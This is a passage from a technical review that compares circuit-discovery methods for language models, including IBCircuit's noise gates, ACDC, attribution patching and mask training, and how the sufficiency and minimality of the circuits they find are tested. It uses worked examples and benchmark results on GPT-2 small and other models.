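*Activation patching* runs the model on an ordinary prompt, overwrites one component's activation with its value on a contrast prompt, and records the change in a metric such as the logit difference. Doing this for every edge of GPT-2 small takes 32,491 forward passes for each batch of prompts.

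ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), a 2023 method, uses patching in a greedy search. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time. According to Seth and colleagues, an edge stays removed if the metric remains within a tolerance of its full-model value, and the search then moves to the next edge in the reduced graph. ACDC needs no linear approximation, but it needs a forward pass for each candidate edge. In CircuitKIT's test on the indirect-object task, finding and evaluating a circuit took 3,322 seconds with ACDC, about 53 times as long as with IBCircuit.

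*Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

s(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u)ᵀ ∂L/∂x_v

Here x_u is the activation of u on the ordinary prompt, x′_u is its activation on the contrast prompt, and L is the metric. The gradient comes from the run on the ordinary prompt. A positive score means patching the edge should lower the metric. Gu and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass to score the whole graph.

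The metric has to be a task score. IBCircuit's output term, the KL divergence from the full model, would give every edge a score of zero, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been patched, so its gradient there is zero.

Attribution patching makes a straight-line estimate, which fails where the model's response is curved. Suppose the probability of "Mary" is sigmoid(x), and x is 4 on the ordinary prompt and −4 on the contrast prompt. Patching lowers the probability from 0.982 to 0.018, a drop of 0.964. But the slope at x = 4 is only 0.018, so attribution patching estimates a drop of 8 × 0.018, or about 0.14.

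The integrated-gradient version averages the slope at several points between the two activations:

s(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u)ᵀ (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂x_v, evaluated at x′_v + (k/m)(x_v − x′_v) for k = 1, …, m

With m = 5, the estimate in the example is 0.957, close to the true 0.964. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) also used five steps in *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods. They distinguish two versions of the method. The first interpolates the model's inputs, and its compute grows with the number of steps. The second interpolates activations layer by layer, so its compute grows with the number of steps times the number of layers. Seth and colleagues describe another variant that replaces the straight line with a path following the model's gradients and takes about twice the compute.

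### Contrast prompts and other replacements

Every method here must replace a removed activation with something, and the choice of replacement is largely separate from the choice between gates, masks and scores.

Replacing an activation with zero or an average requires no second prompt. *Resampling* takes the activation from another prompt of the same task, as *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) does to find inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the model's. *Counterfactual* replacement pairs each prompt with a fixed contrast prompt. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson train a constant replacement that least harms the model's performance. IBCircuit's noise keeps a component's average and variance but removes what depends on the prompt.

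Contrast prompts take work to build, and attribution patching requires both prompts to have the same number of tokens because it subtracts activations position by position. But they let the experimenter specify precisely what to explain. If a prompt and its contrast differ in the names but share the same object, patching leaves information about the object intact. Calibrated noise destroys information about both the names and the object if both vary across the prompts, and the output term then rewards keeping heads that carry information about the object. Mueller and colleagues point out that a contrast prompt with one random name changes the task to preferring the right name over a random one.

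The benchmark shows how much the replacement can matter. Mueller and colleagues measured the share of the model's logit difference recovered by circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Their distance score is the area between the resulting curve and a perfect 1, so 0 is best. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching scored 0.03 with contrast prompts, 0.28 with averages and 0.29 with optimal constants, while random circuits scored 0.75.

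That comparison favours contrast prompts because the benchmark also uses them to test the circuits. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they could check the edges directly. The order changed on this model, where averages had an AUROC (the chance that a true edge ranks above a false one) of 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and contrast prompts 0.73.

| Method | Contrast prompts | Work | Charge for size |
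|---|---|---|---|
| Noise gates (IBCircuit) | not needed for training | forward and backward pass per step, 1,300 or 3,000 epochs | nats passed |
| Subnetwork probing | depends on the replacement | forward and backward pass per step | expected number of open gates |
| Edge pruning | needed | forward and backward pass per step | missing a target number of closed edges |
| ACDC | needed | one forward pass per edge | none, only a tolerance on the metric |
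| Attribution patching | needed in the standard form | two forward passes, one backward | none, the user cuts a ranking |
| With integrated gradients | needed in the standard form | several passes, often five steps | none, the user cuts a ranking |

Bian and colleagues' bottleneck method needs no contrast prompts because it replaces activations with noise. They present this as an advantage of the bottleneck, but on-off masks trained with noise or averages as the replacement and a KL output term would need no contrast prompts either.

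### Swapping parts of IBCircuit

A noise gate and an on-off mask share the same formula, so one can swap their parts to see which part matters. Bian and colleagues made two such swaps on the greater-than behaviour, with gates on attention heads.

The IBCircuit paper also tests a variant that replaces the sigmoid gates controlling the noise with hard-concrete masks, but its account of the result contradicts itself. It reports that the masks gave a better greater-than score than IBCircuit *except* in circuits of fewer than about 45 heads, which would mean the masks won in the larger circuits. It then dismisses the small circuits because every method's output there is far from the full model's, and concludes that IBCircuit is better when more heads remain. That argument makes sense only if the masks won below about 45 heads and the noise gates won above. "Except" is therefore probably a slip,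 and the plotted curves are a safer guide to the comparison than the text.

Even on the reading that favours IBCircuit, the result is awkward for a method meant to find minimal subnetworks. Forty-five heads are 31% of the 144 in GPT-2 small, while the greater-than circuit found by hand has seven. IBCircuit also leaves the MLP layers intact, which should make a small set of heads easier to find. A good small circuit is known to exist in the range that the IBCircuit paper calls less meaningful.

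It's also unclear exactly what this variant trained. An on-off gate often equals exactly 1, where the correct information formula gives an infinite value. The implementation must have kept the gate below 1, changed the formula or computed the penalty from something other than the sampled gate, but the paper does not specify which.

The other variant kept the noise gates and replaced the information term with subnetwork probing's penalty on the chance that a gate is open. It matched IBCircuit in circuits of fewer than 20 heads but did clearly worse in larger ones, on both the greater-than score and the KL divergence. Bian and colleagues conclude that the information term preserves the model's abilities better.

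The table of penalties suggests one reason why. At equal coefficients, the count penalty pushes a nearly shut gate at ω = −3 about 24 times as hard as the information term does, but pushes a wide-open gate at ω = 3 only about a hundredth as hard. It would tend to shut moderately useful heads early and then barely distinguish among those left open, which would spoil the ranking that larger circuits depend on. A different coefficient might have reduced this problem, but the paper does not report tuning the two penalties separately. A sigmoid gate is also never exactly zero, so its "probability of being non-zero" has to come from a borrowed formula.

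Neither experiment covers the indirect-object task, where IBCircuit does better relative to other methods. The two experiments give some support for using the information term as a penalty for noise gates, but they don't settle the choice between noise and on-off masks.

### Does joint training treat the subnetwork as a whole?

Bian and colleagues call their method "holistic" because it trains all the gates together, whereas patching treats components as if they were independent.

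Patching scores can miss heads that duplicate each other. Suppose heads A and B both carry the right name and the later layers need only one copy. Patching either head alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the name. Both heads score zero, so a cut based on the scores removes both and the behaviour disappears. When the gates are trained jointly, the output term of the loss rises once both are mostly closed, and the gradient then opens at least one of them. Attribution patching has the same weakness as exact patching, plus the error of its gradient estimate.

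The objection applies less well to ACDC, though the paper groups it with the independent methods. ACDC tests each edge with its earlier removals in place. If it removes A first, it then finds that B is essential and keeps it. However, ACDC never revisits a decision. If two heads cancel each other out, removing either one changes the output but removing both does not, so ACDC may keep both heads, and noise gates may too.

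IBCircuit differs from on-off mask methods in its noise and its penalty, not in training all components at once. Subnetwork probing and edge pruning also train all their masks together. Bian and colleagues use subnetwork probing as a baseline but leave out edge pruning, the closest rival at the level of edges.

Gu and colleagues offer a case where joint training seems to help. In the indirect-object circuit, four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) steer attention away from the repeated name. Attribution patching gave these heads low scores and lost some of them when it was used to remove about 94% of the edges. Gu and colleagues then used attribution only for a lenient first cut and trained edge masks on the remaining edges, which kept all four heads. They explain the difference by cooperation between heads. However, Wang and colleagues originally found these heads by patching, so measuring exact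 effects can reveal them without joint training. The gradient approximation in attribution patching may be at least as responsible for the lost heads.

### Mask training against attribution

If treating edges together were what mattered most, trained masks should generally score better than attribution methods. Mueller and colleagues tested this with *uniform gradient sampling*, a mask-training method by Li and Janson that keeps the masked model's output close to the full model's and penalises the total size of the masks. The first column below gives AUROC (higher is better) on the model with a known circuit, and the others give the distance score (lower is better).

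| Method, with contrast prompts | Known circuit | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
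| Mask training | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Mask training was about as good as integrated gradients on the indirect-object task and worse on the multiple-choice questions. Mueller and colleagues could not run mask training on the 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter models because it used too much memory. Integrated gradients on the inputs did best on average across all the tasks and models.

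Exact patching measures each edge's effect without approximation, yet it performed best only on GPT-2 small and did far worse on Qwen than the methods that approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that part of the problem may be that it tests each edge separately and so misses interactions between edges, but they also used fewer examples for this slow method. They note that mask training, which considers many edges at once, did not perform best either.

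Gu and colleagues got a result more favourable to masks on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. With about 94% of the edges removed, circuits from edge pruning had an accuracy of 0.772 and a logit difference of 3.48, compared with 0.698 and 3.13 for attribution patching. Edge pruning took 2,921 seconds on one H100 processor, while attribution patching took 4 seconds. Their hybrid method came close to edge pruning, at 0.759 and 3.42, in 1,579 seconds. These results cover one behaviour in one small model, and they tested attribution patching without integrated gradients.

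Later entries to a shared task built on the benchmark improved both approaches. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* modifies only attribution, recomputing the scores on resampled prompts to find edges whose scores are consistent. The best overall entry combined three attribution methods with edge pruning.

Neither Mueller and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues included a bottleneck method among their baselines. Seth and colleagues compared IBCircuit with attribution patching and ACDC on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, and it ranked in the middle of the methods they tested. They did not test on-off masks. The only direct evidence comparing noise gates with on-off masks therefore comes from Bian and colleagues, in their subnetwork-probing baseline and the two swaps.

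When good contrast prompts are available, attribution with integrated gradients is the natural first choice because it takes seconds on a small model and still runs on large ones. Edge pruning is worth the extra computation when a small edge circuit has to be as faithful as possible. Noise gates make most sense when a prompt has no natural contrast, as with free-form questions whose wrong answers are too varied to pair. On-off masks that substitute average activations would be a reasonable alternative in that case too, but nobody appears to have compared the two.

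## Testing whether the subnetwork is sufficient

Ranking and cutting leave a list of components. A four-step sufficiency test measures how much of the behaviour those components can produce on their own.

1. Run the full model on a set of prompts and record a metric, such as the logit difference.
2. Run the model again on the same prompts. Let the kept components compute as usual, and overwrite the output of every other component with a replacement.
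3. Compare the two results.
4. Repeat with subnetworks of other sizes.

In step 2, the kept components don't receive their normal inputs. For example, a kept head in layer 9 reads a residual stream that contains replacements from earlier layers, so the test measures the joint effect of all the dropped components.

Mueller and colleagues and Seth and colleagues put the result on a common scale:

F(C) = (m(C) − m₀) / (m(G) − m₀)

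Here m(C) is the metric for the subnetwork, m(G) is the metric for the full model, and m₀ is a baseline. Mueller and colleagues take the baseline from a model with every component replaced, and Seth and colleagues take it from the full model's output on the contrast prompts. The score is 1 when the subnetwork matches the full model on the metric and 0 when it matches the baseline, but it can also fall below 0 or above 1.

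The subnetwork's score depends on which contrast prompts set the baseline. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.56 and the subnetwork's is 1.78. If the contrast prompts contain unrelated names and give a difference of zero, the subnetwork scores 0.5. If they swap the two names and give −3.56, the same subnetwork scores 0.75.

Researchers must also decide whether a subnetwork should perform as well as possible or match the full model as closely as possible. Mueller and colleagues score these aims separately. The area under the curve of F against size rewards subnetworks that outperform the full model, while the distance score from the previous section penalises them. Removing the heads that suppress the correct name can therefore improve the first score and worsen the second. Bian and colleagues measure performance with logit differences and similarity with KL divergences.

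### Noise in training, contrast prompts in testing

Bian and colleagues trained with Gaussian noise but tested with activations from randomly chosen contrast prompts. For the indirect-object task, they replaced both names with arbitrary ones, and for the greater-than task, they changed the start year to end in 01. Their method therefore needs no contrast prompts to find a subnetwork, but repeating their test on a new behaviour requires writing contrast prompts or choosing another replacement.

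This mismatch probably puts IBCircuit at a disadvantage, because ACDC and attribution patching select components by the effect of contrast activations, which the test also uses. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, attribution patching did far worse on GPT-2 small when circuits were found with averages and tested with contrast prompts. A win for IBCircuit is stronger evidence than it would be in a matched test, but a loss is harder to interpret because the subnetwork may be poor or may not suit the replacement.

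On the greater-than task, the replacement outputs differ systematically from the training noise. During training, a noised head's output varies around its average over all start years. In the test, every dropped head outputs what it would for a start year ending in 01, after which almost any end year is valid. Training with noise never required the subnetwork to counteract that consistent signal.

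The indirect-object test is ambiguous because Bian and colleagues do not specify whether the name that appears twice is still repeated in the contrast prompt. If it is, and the two prompts have the same layout, dropped heads can still pass on the repeated name's position. Using three unrelated names in the contrast prompt would remove that information and make the test harder.

The paper does not report a test that replaces the dropped components with noise after the cut, though such a test would take little compute. If a subnetwork passed with noise but failed with contrast activations, that would show that the search worked under the conditions it used but that the result didn't carry over to other conditions.

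### IBCircuit's published results

Bian and colleagues first checked whether the gate weights pick out the heads in the hand-made circuits for GPT-2 small. They plotted the share of circuit heads found against the share of other heads wrongly included, using the same ten-point steps as in their test of the two loss terms. IBCircuit did better than subnetwork probing, ACDC and attribution patching on the indirect-object task, but worse than ACDC on the greater-than task.

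The ten-point steps are coarse for this purpose. The smallest selection has 14 heads and the greater-than circuit has seven, so even a perfect ranking would include seven wrong heads at the first step. The indirect-object circuit has 26 heads, so the first step can include at most 54% of them. The plots also use the worst case between steps, which lowers every method's curve.

Bian and colleagues suggest that greater-than is harder for IBCircuit because it has many valid answers. This is only partly convincing, because the output term compares whole probability distributions on both behaviours and does not require a single right answer. Still, a distribution spread over many years may depend on more components. The lack of gates on MLP layers could also add to the difficulty, since the hand-made circuit includes four of these layers.

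The sufficiency tests on heads also gave mixed results. On the indirect-object task, IBCircuit had a higher logit difference than the other methods when it kept few heads. When it kept more than 90 heads (63% of the total), its logit difference was lower than theirs, though still about 4.

IBCircuit's smaller logit difference may not be a weakness. Wang and colleagues measured a logit difference of 3.56 for the full model on their prompts. If the value is similar on the prompts used here, the rivals with larger logit differences are further from the full model than IBCircuit is. Bian and colleagues make a weaker defence, that small gaps hardly matter once the logit difference is this large.

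On greater-than, IBCircuit was comparable to ACDC above about 70 heads but worse with few heads. The results with few heads matter most for finding a small explanation, since people found a circuit for this behaviour with seven heads. Bian and colleagues claim in their abstract that IBCircuit finds more faithful and minimal circuits on both behaviours, for nodes as well as edges, but the greater-than results for heads do not support that.

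The edge results are much stronger. On the indirect object task, IBCircuit had a higher logit difference and a lower KL divergence than ACDC and attribution patching as the number of edges fell. It also did better than both on the greater-than task, where its score stayed above 0.5 and its divergence below 0.15 nats even with very few edges. For comparison, Hanna and colleagues measured a score of 0.817 for the full model and 0.727 for the circuit they found by hand.

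These two limits are compatible. If the full model gives valid years a probability of 0.9 and invalid years 0.1, a subnetwork that gives them 0.75 and 0.25 scores 0.5 and has a divergence of at least 0.072 nats. It still favours valid years, but by three to one rather than the full model's nine to one.

The edge comparison is less decisive because Bian and colleagues tuned IBCircuit's β to the circuit size and did not test the integrated-gradient version of attribution on GPT-2 small.

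The paper does include that version for GPT-2 XL, which it tests only on indirect object identification. IBCircuit kept between 30,000 and 70,000 of the model's 2,235,025 edges, or 1.3% to 3.1%. The paper describes this range as 97% to 98.5% of the edges, which is roughly the share removed.

On GPT-2 XL, IBCircuit probably matched attribution patching with integrated gradients and beat the plain version. The sentence reporting the result is ambiguous because it names attribution patching as both the method IBCircuit matches and the one it beats, but these two versions were the only other methods compared. The comparison covers only the logit difference, so it shows that IBCircuit runs at 1.5 billion parameters and is competitive there on one metric.

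### An independent run of six methods

Seth and colleagues compared their own version of IBCircuit with five other methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They used one seed, with 256 prompts to find the circuits and another 256 to test them. EAP-GP is the variant of attribution patching from the previous section whose path follows the model's gradients. CD-T (contextual decomposition) splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and tracks both through the model without using gradients.

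| Method | F, contrast activations | F, zeros | Recall of hand-found heads | Jaccard overlap | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching (EAP) | 1.000 | 0.883 | 0.600 | 0.429 | 66 |
| With integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.600 | 0.429 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 0.133 | 0.071 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 63 |
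| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 25 |

The first two score columns use the F scale. Other figures in the CircuitKIT paper suggest that the baseline on this task is close to zero. For one subnetwork of Llama-3.2-1B, Seth and colleagues report a logit difference of −0.57, compared with 1.69 for the full model, and a score of −0.35. These values imply a baseline of about 0.02. If the baseline for GPT-2 small is similar, IBCircuit's score of 0.490 means that its subnetwork reached about half of the full model's logit difference.

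This is a low score for a subnetwork that was probably large. The protocol gives a sparsity of 0.3 for this run but not the number of nodes kept. In CircuitKIT's other studies, the same setting kept about 70% of nodes, including 371 of 528 in Llama-3.2-1B, which would mean about 110 of the 156 nodes in GPT-2 small. That estimate is likely but not certain, because a separate demonstration on GPT-2 small lists a circuit size of 46, close to 30% of the nodes. In that demonstration, the integrated-gradient method scored 0.970 with contrast activations and 0.332 with zeros, compared with 1.000 and 0.698 in the table.

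A perfect score is also much less impressive for a circuit that keeps 70% of the model than for a small one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits that keep 5% of the model. Of 59 circuits found with plain attribution patching, 17 scored below 0.3 on the same kind of data used to find them, and four of those scored zero or less.

Seth and colleagues report that the integrated-gradient circuit in GPT-2 small scored 2.1 times as high as a random subgraph of equal size, but they don't say which replacement they used. If they used contrast activations, the random subgraph would score about 0.48, and IBCircuit's 0.490 would be no better than chance. If they used zeros, it would score about 0.33, well below IBCircuit's 0.709. Running the random baseline beside IBCircuit under both replacements would show whether IBCircuit beats chance in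 each case.

### Why the replacement can reverse a ranking

IBCircuit ranks fifth of six when the replacement activations come from contrast inputs and third when they are zeros, where it narrowly beats integrated gradients. The same switch to zeros drops EAP-GP from a tie for first to fifth. The subnetworks are the same in both columns, so the replacement alone accounts for the changes in rank.

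A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the logit difference equals k(s₁ + s₂). Component k outputs 1 on every prompt. Components s₁ and s₂ each output 1.78 on an ordinary prompt and 0 on a contrast prompt with unrelated names. The full model's logit difference on an ordinary prompt is then 3.56. The table compares two subnetworks of equal size.

| Components kept | Logit difference, contrast activations | Logit difference, zeros |
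|---|---|---|
| s₁ and s₂ | 3.56 | 0 |
| s₁ and k | 1.78 | 1.78 |

With contrast activations, k stays at 1, so the subnetwork doesn't need to include it, and the first subnetwork is better. Replacing k with zero removes it, and s₁ and s₂ then have no effect. The choice between the subnetworks therefore depends on whether k, which is the same on every prompt, counts as part of the behaviour.

CircuitKIT's results fit this pattern. All four methods that use contrast prompts to find a circuit scored lower with zeros, while the two that don't, IBCircuit and CD-T, scored higher. Methods that rank components by how much they differ between a prompt and its contrast will tend to drop components like k. But with only six methods and one seed, the pattern could be a coincidence.

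The example doesn't fully explain IBCircuit's higher score, because calibrated noise also leaves a constant like k unchanged. But noise removes everything that varies across the training prompts, including features that a prompt shares with its contrast, such as the object or the sentence template. Zeros also remove these features, but activations from a paired contrast prompt preserve them. IBCircuit may therefore keep components that help in the zero test but are unnecessary in the contrast test.

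The same method can also give very different results on different models. Using integrated gradients on indirect objects, Seth and colleagues got 1.000 with contrast activations and 0.244 with zeros on Gemma-2-2B, but 0.977 and 1.000, respectively, on Phi-2. Gemma's circuit therefore looks slightly better than Phi-2's with contrast activations but far worse with zeros.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed how much a single circuit's score can change with the details of the test. They used the hand-made indirect-object circuit, which had recovered 87% of the logit difference in its original test.

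- Replacing edges instead of whole nodes gave substantially higher scores.
- Activations from prompts with three unrelated names gave lower scores than averages over such prompts, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
- Replacing dropped components at every token, and kept ones nowhere, gave lower scores than also replacing kept components at tokens where the circuit doesn't use them.

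Some combinations gave scores below 0% and others above 100%. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with edges at specific tokens, had a median score well over 100%.

Seth and colleagues cite this work as showing that the replacement can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. But its main experiments measure changes in a fixed circuit's score and do not rank methods, so CircuitKIT's own two columns are more direct evidence of a reversal.

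The averaging method also changes the result. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 6 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 71%, while averaging the two separate percentages gives 125%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages also gave a higher result on the real circuit. They also found that the percentages for the middle half of the prompts could span up to 50 percentage points, so a good average can hide many prompts on which the circuit behaves unlike the model. The same applies to IBCircuit, whose training loss and published scores are both averages.

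Another of their cases shows that contrast activations can add misleading information as well as delete information. Pythia-2.8B had to name an athlete's sport from three options. When every component was replaced by its average, the model answered correctly about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When the replacements were activations from an athlete in a different sport, it never answered correctly, because they supplied a wrong answer. In the second test, a dropped component can therefore push the model toward a wrong answer, and a subnetwork has to overcome that effect as well as produce the behaviour.

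### Why the two accounts of IBCircuit differ

Bian and colleagues report a logit difference of around 4 with more than 90 heads. Seth and colleagues report about half of the full model's logit difference with probably about 110 nodes. The two set-ups differ in several ways.

| | Bian and colleagues | Seth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Components ranked | 144 heads | 144 heads and 12 MLP layers |
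| MLP layers during the test | all intact | kept or replaced like heads |
| Sizes tested | a range | one |
| Replacement | random contrast prompts | paired contrast prompts, and zeros |
| What contrast activations overwrite | outputs of dropped heads | edges outside the circuit |
| Training | 1,300 epochs | 1,000 epochs by default |
| Loss | KL from the full model plus β times the information term | separately weighted task and information terms |

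The accounts partly agree on the ranking. Bian and colleagues also found IBCircuit behind the other methods in the size range that includes 70% of the components. They found it ahead with few heads, which a test at a single large size can't show.

The difference in score levels is harder to explain, and the MLP layers seem the most likely cause. In the original experiments, every MLP layer works normally no matter how few heads remain. In CircuitKIT's version, a poor ranking can remove MLP layers too, which could lower the score even if the right heads remain. The gates also have to suit both heads and MLP layers, whose penalties may be on different scales if the implementation sums over dimensions.

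A difference in the loss could matter just as much, and can't be ruled out because the CircuitKIT paper gives no formulas for its two loss terms. Rerunning CircuitKIT's version at a range of sizes with the MLP gates fixed open would help. If IBCircuit then performed best with few heads, the choice of components and size would explain most of the disagreement.

ACDC's relative performance also differed, from strongest for greater-than heads in the original tests to weakest overall in CircuitKIT's. ACDC searches over edges, but each group converted its output to a ranking of nodes, so neither result tests ACDC's search on its own. Seth and colleagues attribute its low score to fitting a variable set of edges into a fixed number of nodes.

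### Overlap with a hand-made circuit

Comparing a subnetwork with one that people found by hand seems to avoid the problem of choosing a replacement. *MechRL* (2026) argues that recovering published components is evidence that a search has found a real mechanism. A search can reach a high score by exploiting the way the score works, but people found those components without using the search's reward. *MechRL* combines this check with a comparison against random subgraphs of equal size.

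CircuitKIT compares each method's 15 highest-ranked nodes with 15 heads from the hand-made circuit, so the recall figures correspond to nine heads for attribution patching, five for IBCircuit and two for ACDC. Fifteen nodes drawn at random from 156 would include 1.4 of these heads on average. The chance of including at least five is below 1%, but the chance of including at least two is 44%. IBCircuit's ranking therefore clearly contains information about the hand-made circuit, while ACDC's two heads don't show whether its ranking does.

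The reference list is incomplete, which may affect IBCircuit more than the other methods. The hand-made circuit has at least 26 heads, so a head outside CircuitKIT's list of 15 may still belong to it. The head classes named in CircuitKIT's protocol leave out the heads that suppress the correct name. IBCircuit's output term favors keeping those heads, which would count as errors here. MLP layers always count as errors because Wang and colleagues did not intervene on them. CD-T filled 12 of its 15 places with MLP layers, which largely explains its recall of zero.

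Attribution patching may also agree with the reference circuit partly because the two share a procedure. Wang and colleagues found the circuit by replacing activations with values from contrast prompts, and attribution patching estimates the effect of that kind of replacement. IBCircuit doesn't use contrast prompts, so its five heads are more independent evidence, though there are fewer of them.

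Even a known circuit is correct only for a particular way of replacing the activations outside it. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program, which outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters. The circuit needs this edge if removed activations are replaced with zeros, which destroy the position information, but not if they are replaced with activations from another prompt, which preserve it. The 2023 ACDC work had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, but the three methods it scored use or approximate replacement from other prompts, and none fully recovered that circuit. ACDC already worked on edges, and Miller and colleagues adapted the other two methods to do the same. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when the reference included only the edges needed when activations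 come from other prompts.

High overlap also does not guarantee sufficiency. In CircuitKIT's comparison, EAP-GP found ten of the 15 heads in the hand-made circuit, the most of any method, yet scored only 0.217 under zero ablation. IBCircuit found five and scored 0.709. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that moderate overlap between two circuits does not predict faithfulness, and notes that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency. A hand-made circuit is therefore a questionable standard unless it passes the same test as the new circuit.

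Low overlap does not show that a subnetwork is wrong, either. CD-T scored 0.894 and 1.000 without any head from the list, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) formally defines the case in which two faithful circuits share few edges. Five of IBCircuit's 15 heads are on the list, which is good evidence that its gate weights pick up part of the mechanism that people found. This overlap does not show whether the other ten belong to a different working route, should have been on the list, or aren't needed for the behaviour.

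## Testing whether the subnetwork is minimal

A subnetwork can reproduce a behaviour and still contain components that contribute nothing to it. A minimal subnetwork should have no such components, but researchers use "minimal" for three different claims: that the subnetwork has few components, that it would fail if any one of them were removed, or that its gates let through little information, measured in nats.

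Bian and colleagues describe an ideal minimal circuit as one with only essential components. Removing any one of them would make the circuit fail. However, they measure size, reasoning that a circuit with fewer nodes or edges and a high score is less likely to contain inessential components. Size is a fair way to compare two methods at the same score, but it can't show that every component of the smaller circuit is essential.

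Having few heads, having no unnecessary heads and having a low information penalty are separate properties of a circuit. A circuit of 20 heads is small even if five of them do nothing. If a behaviour needs 100 heads, its circuit is large, though it may contain no unnecessary heads. Twenty heads with gates at 0.25 have a combined information penalty of 2.0 nats per dimension, less than half the 4.6 nats for a single head with its gate at 0.99.

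IBCircuit's training loss reduces the amount of information passing through the gates, measured in nats, and a cutoff then keeps the k highest-ranked components. Neither step tests whether the subnetwork would still work with fewer components. If a behaviour needs 12 heads and the user sets k to 20, the cutoff adds the eight highest-ranked heads that the behaviour doesn't need. The cutoff also opens every kept gate fully, so the information measured during training no longer applies to the final subnetwork.

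### Leaving out one component at a time

A direct test removes each component in turn.

1. Choose prompts that played no part in training, a replacement and a metric m, and measure m(C) for the subnetwork C.
2. For each component c in C, replace c as well as everything outside C, and record δ(c) = |m(C) − m(C without c)|.
3. If the smallest δ is below a set tolerance, drop that component and repeat step 2 on what remains.
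4. Stop when every remaining component has a δ above the tolerance.

Removing components one at a time prevents the loss of both copies of a duplicated signal. Testing a circuit of 26 heads this way takes 26 runs in the first round and at most 351 in total. A circuit of 1,000 edges could take about 500,000 runs, so testing a random sample of edges is more practical.

Bian and colleagues do not report a leave-one-out test for heads or edges, and nobody else appears to have published one for a noise-gate subnetwork. Seth and colleagues' CircuitKIT would be convenient for running this test, since it connects its discovery methods to six diagnostics and matched baselines.

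A subnetwork that passes the leave-one-out test may still contain a smaller sufficient one. For example, if two heads cancel each other, removing either one alone would make the subnetwork insufficient, but removing both might not. This could not happen if adding components to a sufficient subnetwork never made it insufficient. Any smaller sufficient subnetwork would then stay sufficient as one added components back until only one was missing, and the leave-one-out test would have found that this component could be removed.

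*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers several forms of minimality. It uses neural network verification, which proves a statement for every input in a continuous range instead of checking sampled prompts. Its guarantees depend on a property it calls circuit monotonicity, and in its experiments they were substantially stronger than those from sampling.

### A statistical test for unnecessary edges

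The tolerance is hard to set because removing even a useless edge usually changes the output a little. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, estimate how large that change is. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the newly added edges and record the change in score. Repeating this gives a distribution of changes for edges that presumably do nothing. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if the change from removing it is not unusually large for that distribution.

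Testing many edges produces false alarms, so the minimality test divides the significance level by the number of edges. With 1,000 edges and an overall level of 5%, an edge counts as unnecessary only if its p-value is below 0.00005. A circuit passes if no edge meets this threshold, which does not prove that every edge is needed.

Shi and colleagues found that two circuits hard-coded into models passed the minimality test, as did the discovered circuits for induction (continuing a repeated sequence) and for completing code documentation. The discovered circuits for indirect-object identification and greater-than failed. The caption of the results table describes a tick as a rejected hypothesis, which would reverse these results, but the text makes clear that ticks mark passes. They also found that two of the discovered circuits approximated the model about as well after losing 20% of their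 edges.

Both of the reference circuits used to evaluate IBCircuit therefore contain unnecessary edges, and a method that recovered the circuits in full would recover those edges too. Wang and colleagues had a reason to include backup heads. Their own check kept a head if removing it mattered once certain other heads were also removed, and backup heads meet that condition.

### Two copies of one signal

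Duplicates can also make the noise objective and the leave-one-out test disagree. The following example is calculated from the gate formula, not taken from a paper.

Suppose two components output the same signal s, with mean zero and variance one, and later layers read only their sum. Suppose also that those layers respond to the pattern of s but not its size. The noise on the two components is independent, and the information term sums the correct single-component penalty over both gates.

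If one replaces a component with its average, one copy is enough. The sum falls from 2s to s, with nothing added. Noise replacement is different because a closed gate keeps adding noise to the sum. For gates λ₁ and λ₂,

sum = (λ₁ + λ₂)s + (1 − λ₁)ε₁ + (1 − λ₂)ε₂

The signal-to-noise ratio in the table is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise.

| Gates | Signal | Noise variance | Signal-to-noise ratio | Information term (nats) |
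|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | s | 1 | 1 | unbounded |
| 0.99 and 0 | 0.99s | 1.00 | 0.98 | 4.60 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | s | 0.5 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 0.41 and 0.41 | 0.83s | 0.69 | 1 | 0.58 |

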